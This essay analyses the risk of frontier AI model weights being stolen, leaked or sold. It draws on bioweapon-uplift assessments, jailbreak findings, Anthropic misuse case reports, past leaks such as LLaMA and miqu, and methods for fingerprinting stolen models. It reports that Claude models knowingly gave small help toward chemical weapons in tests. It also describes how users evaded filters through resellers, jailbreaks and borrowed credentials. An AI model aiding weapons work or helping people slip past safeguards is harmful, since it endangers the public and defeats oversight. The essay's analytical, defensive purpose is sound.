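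OpenAI was judging its own product and wanted to publish it, so the result calls for some caution. The method suits the question well because it tests the kind of adapted model that an attacker would use. But the result is old and can't show where a 2026 model such as GLM-5.3 stands. Judging each release by what it adds to the last one can also miss the combined effect, because ten releases could each add a little and together take a group past the threshold.

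Anthropic uses two thresholds for its models, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic judged that its strongest models can help with known weapons but have not reached CB-2. The June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Few terrorist groups are well resourced, so this raises more concern about states than about terrorists.

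These judgements are partly precautionary. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections against weapons work with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it described them as a precaution. It now says that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, and that it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models. That doesn't show that the current models would help. The uncertainty may not matter much to a company deciding whether to install filters, but a group deciding whether to risk a break-in would want to know whether the stolen model would work.

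The Next Web reports that SaferAI put the open model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological tasks. If the lag of four to seven months measured for hacking also holds for biology, open models would match Fable 5 between October 2026 and January 2027. That is a big assumption, because the published lag estimates mostly come from programming, hacking and general tests.

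The lag between frontier and open-weight models matters less to terrorists than to hackers, because terrorists can usually wait. A hacker who waits six months may find that companies have fixed the flaw he planned to exploit, but knowledge of biology doesn't stop working in the same way. A group that expects to spend years on a weapon gains little by getting a model six months before an open-weight equivalent appears. It would have more reason to hurry if it thought the police were closing in, or if it expected companies to stop publishing strong models.

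Distillation could also give terrorists some of the benefit of theft without their having to steal anything. Anthropic reports from its own research that a model trained on a frontier model's answers can gain dangerous abilities in biology even when few of those answers are about biology, because it picks up general reasoning skill. The frontier model's safeguards don't carry over. Anthropic has an interest in making distillation sound dangerous, since it loses business to the companies it accuses of distilling Claude. But if the finding is right, Chinese open models trained on Claude's answers have already given some of Claude's ability to anyone who downloads them.

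### Refusals and missing safeguards

A model may refuse a dangerous question that it is able to answer. CAISI tested for refusals with a private set of sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered them more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct, so the results are evidence about safeguards, not skill. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks in SaferAI's test. Those tasks were dual-use, meaning they have both peaceful and harmful applications, which may be why they drew fewer refusals than CAISI's questions.

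GLM-5.2 was moderately resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. When CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks, the model's answers often became less detailed. But people can remove an open model's refusals, so CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make removing them laborious.

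Closed models' safeguards can also fail. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of help to efforts to develop chemical weapons in some of Anthropic's computer-use tests. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that work on almost any request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company that learns of such a weakness can fix it for all its customers at once, but nobody can fix copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

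A terrorist who wants a model without safeguards does not need to steal one. A stolen model could give better answers, though, and that could matter most to a novice. CBS News reported that the security company Mindgard took a week to jailbreak Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and get it to produce material on terrorist plots and biological weapons. The report mentions no test of whether any of it would have worked. Hong and colleagues point out that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer, so a model that answers everything and is often wrong could delay a group by months.

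Closed models may also contain dangerous knowledge that developers have kept out of open ones by filtering the training text. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which filtering greatly reduced what a model knew about dangerous biology, but they note that OpenAI's attempt to filter gpt-oss didn't work. If every developer of open models filtered its training text effectively, theft would become more attractive. But one strong open model trained without filtering would remove that incentive. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

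### The scientists who used Claude

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". All five cases concern working scientists, although the wording suggests terrorists. Anthropic does not claim they meant harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

The first case began in May, when Anthropic's filter blocked a grant application for research meant to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that disguised the origin of requests from dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and then changed the service to send biology questions to other companies' models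 with looser safeguards.

In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher did all of it with two of the company's weakest models. Anthropic thinks Claude's help was mostly clerical. In the third, a customer of another reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and the filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

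The last two researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins as part of state-supported programmes, mostly for medical purposes. One asked Claude to describe some of the substances vaguely in progress reports. The filters let most of this work through because Anthropic designed them to keep information about known weapons from novices, not to judge the intentions of experts working on new compounds.

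These cases are good evidence that scientists in state programmes want American models enough to use false identities and resellers to get them, but much weaker evidence about demand for weapons. Anthropic checked 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers hostile and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic does not take the five cases as a sign that an attack using Claude's help is imminent.

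They contain no evidence that terrorists are looking for better models, but a group using a downloaded model to work on a weapon would not have appeared in them. A terrorist using Claude might look like a scientist, since Anthropic thinks the more sophisticated users hide their purpose behind plausible research.

The cases are more informative about what people do when a filter stops them. The platform's operator sent the questions elsewhere, and the bird flu researcher settled for a weaker model. Neither needed to steal the weights. A terrorist in the same position would have the same options, and could also use open models, which don't pass questions on to anyone.

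### Rockets, drones and recruits

Anthropic's report also describes a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude to write software for guided rockets and missiles. Anthropic does not link the cell to any named organisation. The cell used several copies of Claude at once in place of human engineers, with one writing code and another checking it. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the cell had built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

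In another case, a small team in Russia that Anthropic believes to be freelancers used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets without a human. Both groups already had the hardware and some expertise. A model mostly saved them the cost of hiring programmers, so its value to them was a matter of degree.

Open models are weaker than frontier models at large programming jobs, as CAISI's private test of GLM-5.2 showed, so a stolen model would probably help a drone builder somewhat. But an armed group could download GLM-5.3 and accept slower progress, which seems much more sensible than trying to steal a model from an AI laboratory. Many drone attacks need no new software.

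Planning an attack is often mainly a matter of collecting public information. Anthropic found an account linked to Iran that used Claude to compile handbooks on American naval forces from photograph captions, ship and aircraft signals and other open sources. Open models can already do this kind of long, dull work, and a model that scored a few points higher on a benchmark wouldn't help much.

The closest evidence on recruitment comes from fraud. The dating-app operation described in the previous section used more than 4,700 fake personas, which talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Claude wrote about 2.4 million messages, and a smaller model from another company suggested replies for the real people the operation had hired. A group looking for recruits could run similar conversations with an open model, and the operation's use of a smaller model for part of the writing suggests that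 the group would not need a frontier model. The dating scam does not show whether people recruited this way would go on to do anything violent.

### Could a terrorist group take the weights?

RAND puts well-resourced terrorist organisations in the same category as criminal syndicates, OC3, but they are probably among the weaker hackers there. Some armed movements have competent hackers, often with a state's help, but most terrorist groups would hack less well than a gang like ShinyHunters.

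A sympathiser who already worked at a laboratory would have a better chance than an outside hacker. But if the laboratory met SL3, the sympathiser would still need an accomplice or a gap in the rules on approving sensitive actions.

Getting an account would be easier than stealing weights. The contractors who used Mythos Preview for two weeks without its biological filters needed only a key, and resellers kept supplying Claude to the scientists in Anthropic's September cases despite repeated bans. A terrorist group could do a lot with two weeks of a strong unfiltered model, though a year-long project would need several such lapses. An accidental lapse seems a more realistic danger than terrorists breaking in to copy terabytes of weights.

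Even with stolen weights, the group would still have to do the practical work, and history suggests that this is hard. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed. Aum is about the best example of a group for which a very good model might have made the difference, since it already had the money, the laboratories and the intention. But any group with those advantages could also recruit another biologist, who could demonstrate laboratory techniques as well as explain them.

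Khanna warned that theft of a frontier model by a hostile non-state actor could endanger all of humanity. The table uses invented numbers to test this claim. It assumes a group has a 5% chance of stealing the model, which is probably too high, and multiplies that by how much the stolen model raises the group's chance of making a weapon.

| Invented case | Chance of success with an open model | Chance with the stolen model | Risk added by the possible theft |
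|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model is good enough | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Only the closed model is good enough | 1 in 1,000 | 100 in 1,000 | about 1 in 200 |
| Both models are good enough | 100 in 1,000 | 110 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

Khanna has the second case in mind, and he would be right to worry about it, since a 1 in 200 chance of catastrophe is far too high. The third case is worse for the world, but theft matters little in it because every group could download a model that was good enough.

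The evidence on novices fits the first case best, at least for the models of 2025. Which case fits groups with trained scientists is much less clear, because nobody has published a trial with them. Harm on the scale Khanna describes would also require a disease that spreads from person to person, and probably one that existing vaccines and treatments could not contain. Such a disease is closer to the new weapons of CB-2 than to the known ones of CB-1, and Anthropic judged in June that its models had not reached CB-2. That judgment covers only Anthropic's models, and a company could train a model that reaches CB-2 and keep it for internal use. Outsiders might not know that the second case applied until the company told them.

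## Stolen models that are sold or published

A gang that stole a frontier model could make money from it without running it, by demanding a ransom from the developer or selling the weights to a government. A thief who believes that everyone should have the best models could publish the weights online. The value of the theft then depends on what other people would do with the model. If the thief publishes it, those people include many who could never have stolen it themselves.

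### What a stolen model might sell for

There is no public record of anyone selling the weights of a frontier model, so the closest guide to their price is what hackers have asked for stolen code. In May 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP offered about 450 code repositories from the French AI company Mistral. The group said they included software for training and running models. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the group asked for $25,000, promised to sell to only one buyer, invited Mistral to bid, and threatened to publish everything if nobody bought it within a week. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* adds that the forum post included no samples a buyer could check. Mistral confirmed a break-in but said the hackers had not reached its core code. That month the group also took about 3,800 internal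 repositories from GitHub and reportedly asked more than $50,000 for them, according to the security company Sophos.

Banerjee guesses that a state might pay $100 million or more for a frontier model, at least 4,000 times what TeamPCP asked for the material stolen from Mistral. That price isn't a fair test of his guess, because he was pricing finished weights, which a buyer can use straight away, and an intelligence service wouldn't buy on a criminal forum.

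A better guide to the price is what it would cost a government to steal the model. RAND's OC4 operation costs up to $10 million. If such operations succeed one time in five, the invented chance used earlier, a government spends about $50 million per success and has little reason to pay a gang Banerjee's $100 million. That figure makes more sense if the government expects to succeed less than one time in ten, or can't wait a year. Banerjee assumes that only countries competing to build the most advanced AI would buy. In practice that mostly means China, which has the best chance of stealing the model and has good models of its own. Countries that would struggle to steal one, such as Iran, mostly lack the chips to get $100 million worth of use out of it.

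The logs of other people's conversations that Martindale describes are also for sale, and they cost less than a stolen model. They can't replace the weights, but they might be enough for a company that only wants training material for its own model.

Stolen weights are awkward to sell because the seller can keep a copy and sell it again, and because the buyer can't easily check that the seller has them. For example, a government might pay a gang $100 million for a model that its main rival lacks, but only $20 million if the rival has it too (both figures are invented). If the government sees a 50% chance that the gang will also sell to the rival, the model is worth $60 million to it. If it also sees a 50% chance that the gang doesn't have the weights, the offer is worth only $30 million. The gang could let the government test the model with questions, but this wouldn't prove that the gang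 has the weights, because it could be passing the questions on to an ordinary paid account.

The Mistral code may be an example of resale. In September somebody offered code that looked much like the files from May, and Mistral denied a second breach, according to Amir's *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (2026). The offer could also have been a scam, but neither a resale nor a scam would reassure a buyer who had been promised the only copy.

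A gang that demands a ransom from the developer doesn't have to find a buyer. But if the developer paid, it couldn't check that the gang had deleted the weights, and the gang could come back for more money. Open models also give the developer less reason to pay, because publication does little commercial damage if anyone can already download something nearly as good. The developer of a restricted model has more reason to pay, since publication would give access to the people it meant to exclude.

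Selling stolen goods also exposes the thief. Australian police arrested two men on 26 August and charged them as alleged leading members of TeamPCP, according to Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026). The police say the group broke into more than a thousand organisations, so the Mistral sale was a small part of the case.

### Insiders

An employee might be able to steal a model without a criminal gang's help. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He took more than 2,000 pages of documents about Google's AI chips and the software that connects them, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). Ding used the documents to pursue business ventures in China, including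 a company he had founded.

In October, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a recording device hidden behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI says nobody took weights, source code or customer data, according to Constantin's *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (2026). Prosecutors have not publicly alleged a motive or a foreign government's involvement, and the engineer is presumed innocent. A microphone in a meeting room would pick up plans and methods, which the experts RAND consulted thought were easier to steal than weights. Neither case shows that an insider could sell a model.

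### LLaMA and miqu

The two best-known leaks of weights began with people who had legitimate access. On 24 February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers. The largest version had 65 billion parameters. In Meta's tests, LLaMA beat OpenAI's older GPT-3 on all 20 tasks. A week later somebody posted a link to the whole package on the forum 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Users quickly copied it to GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed requests to remove the copies. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also share it with others, so Meta had no single server to shut down.

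In June two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had vetted them, and what it had done to track misuse. Their letter gives the example of a message in which somebody pretends to be a person's son and asks for money, which LLaMA wrote and ChatGPT refused to write (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat. In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download and for most companies to use commercially. So the leak didn't make Meta more secretive, though Meta may have planned to publish Llama 2 anyway.

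A Mistral model leaked in January 2024. Around 28 January, a user called "Miqu Dev" put it on Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b, according to Gao's *Where does Miqu come from?* (2024). Early tests by enthusiasts found it as good as or better than Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, and on one benchmark it beat every model except GPT-4, according to The Decoder. In a 31 January post reproduced by TechBriefly (2024), Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2, and said the leaked copy was compressed and carried a hidden watermark.

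Mistral doesn't seem to have fought the leak. Mensch apparently started a thread on the model's Hugging Face page, *Might consider attribution*, where commenters cheered him on and asked for the uncompressed version. He also hinted that Mistral had something better coming. In late February the company released Mistral Large, a stronger model, and kept its weights private.

Both companies could be relaxed about the leaks because Meta was about to give away a better model and Mistral had already moved on from the leaked one. A company whose business depends on a restricted model would react differently, but it would have the same trouble removing copies. When Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code in 2026, it asked GitHub to remove more than 8,000 repositories, then cut the request to one copy and 96 offshoots after owners of legitimate projects complained, according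 to CPO Magazine. A frontier model is much bigger than that code, but Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, takes only about a day and a half to download at 100 megabits a second.

### Curious people with access to Mythos

There seem to be no publicly known thefts or leaks of a closed frontier model's weights in 2025 or 2026. In the closest case, members of a private Discord group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but not to its weights, on the day Anthropic announced it in April 2026. They used the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. They guessed the model's online location from details in a data breach at Mercor, a recruitment start-up, and from the names of Anthropic's other models.

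The group that accessed Mythos without authorization reportedly built simple websites with the model and said it only wanted to try it out. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'* reports that Anthropic found no evidence that the access went beyond a supplier's systems. It isn't clear whether this access was connected to the contractors who had a key for two weeks.

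The members could not have published Mythos Preview because they never had the weights. But they put considerable effort into getting access to a model for fun, and they had reportedly used other unreleased Anthropic models too. Money and military advantage don't explain why such people do this, so a short lag may not discourage them. It may not discourage some of the hacktivists Banerjee has in mind either. Although Kimi K3 already gives the public a good model, someone who objects to a company restricting a particular model still has a reason to steal that one.

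### Tracing a stolen copy

A thief who published a model could stay anonymous, but probably couldn't hide where the model came from. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, a 2026 survey, separates methods of identifying a model that need its weights from those that need only its answers. If the weights are published, the developer can compare them directly with its own. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) measures how widely the weights vary in each part of a model, a pattern that is meant to survive further training. It used this method to compare Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, and Huawei denied copying Qwen.

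If the thief keeps the weights and sells access, the developer can test the model only by asking it questions. Banerjee's secret passphrase would work until the thief retrained the model or blocked strange inputs. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) spreads the mark over many ordinary-looking questions, so no single answer reveals it. Suppose an unrelated model gives the marked answer to half of the questions and the stolen one, after retraining, still gives it to 70%. If the developer asks 100 questions and gets 70 marked answers, an unrelated model would give at least that many only about once in 25,000 such tests.

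These methods are less proven against a thief who knows about them. *EverTracer* (2025), which looks for text the developer made the model memorise, acknowledges that nobody has systematically studied deliberate attempts to erase such memories. All these methods need access to the model or its answers, so they can't find a copy on an intelligence service's private machines.

### Who gains when a model is published

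Publishing a stolen model would immediately give everyone access to it, closing the gap between that model and the best open one. A gap would open again when a developer released a better closed model. If open models would otherwise have taken four to seven months to catch up, everyone would get that level of capability that much sooner.

When a stolen model is published, the people least able to steal it gain the most. In the earlier invented example, a state with a 20% chance of stealing the model could expect 4 of its 20 units of value before costs, and a terrorist group with a 0.5% chance could expect 0.1. Publication would give both the full 20, which is five times the state's expected value from stealing and 200 times the group's. The model wouldn't be worth the same to both, though, since the group might have no use for most of its abilities.

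If someone published Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, the published copy would lack the filters on Anthropic's servers. Publishing Mythos Preview would change much less, because GLM-5.3 has nearly caught up with it at attacking browsers.

- **China** would gain the least relative to what it has. Its laboratories could question the model without limit and train their own on the answers, but so could everyone else. If Chinese intelligence already had a secret copy, it would lose its advantage.
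- **Russia, Iran and North Korea** would get a better hacking tool without risking an operation. They could also run it on hacked servers without worrying about discovery, since holding a copy would no longer prove a theft.
- **Criminals** would no longer need stolen accounts for their hardest jobs, and no company could ban them.
- **Terrorists** would gain most in the case Khanna fears, where the closed model is good enough for a biological weapon and open models are not.

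Law-abiding defenders would gain less than attackers from a published stolen model. In June 2026 a US export order cut off the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, from Anthropic's Mythos, while some early testers such as Cisco kept access to the preview, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). ENISA could hardly use stolen weights even if they were published, and neither could most hospitals or banks.

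One argument for open models is weaker when the model is stolen. In July more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, argued that open models help defenders find and repair flaws. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open models to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents after filters on closed models blocked its work. But defenders benefit only if they are free to use the model. A developer that publishes its own weights gives them that freedom and can warn software makers first, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, while a thief does neither.

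The model would still need too much hardware to run on a home computer. If it is about the size of Kimi K3, running one copy would take around 16 H200 chips. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, that is about $1,150 a day, which a gang could afford and a lone extremist could perhaps manage for a week or two. Criminals might also sell access by subscription, as they did with WormGPT, so their customers would not need chips. Mass surveillance would still take thousands of chips.

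### Why a state would keep the weights secret

A state that stole a frontier model would have good reasons to keep it secret. Publishing it would give it to criminals and the state's rivals, and would invite the sanctions and tighter security described earlier. A state determined to hurt an American company might accept these consequences, but it could do as much damage by publishing the company's private emails.

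Keeping the secret for long would be harder. The more people use a stolen model, the more likely one of them is to talk, steal it or leave a copy where a victim can find it. If each government holding the weights had a 10% chance a year of losing control of them (an invented figure), sharing them with two allies would raise the yearly chance of at least one government losing control from 10% to 27%.

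Letting companies train on the stolen model would be risky too, because outsiders can test what those companies release. In September, American agencies publicly named six Chinese companies they accused of distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026). A company caught training on stolen weights could expect at least to be named publicly.

States have lost control of secret tools before. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that researchers traced to America's National Security Agency. A month later North Korean hackers used one of them in WannaCry, a worm that locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw that the tool exploited, so computers with the update were safe from it. No update could protect computers from a published model in the same way,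 because the model would go on finding new flaws.
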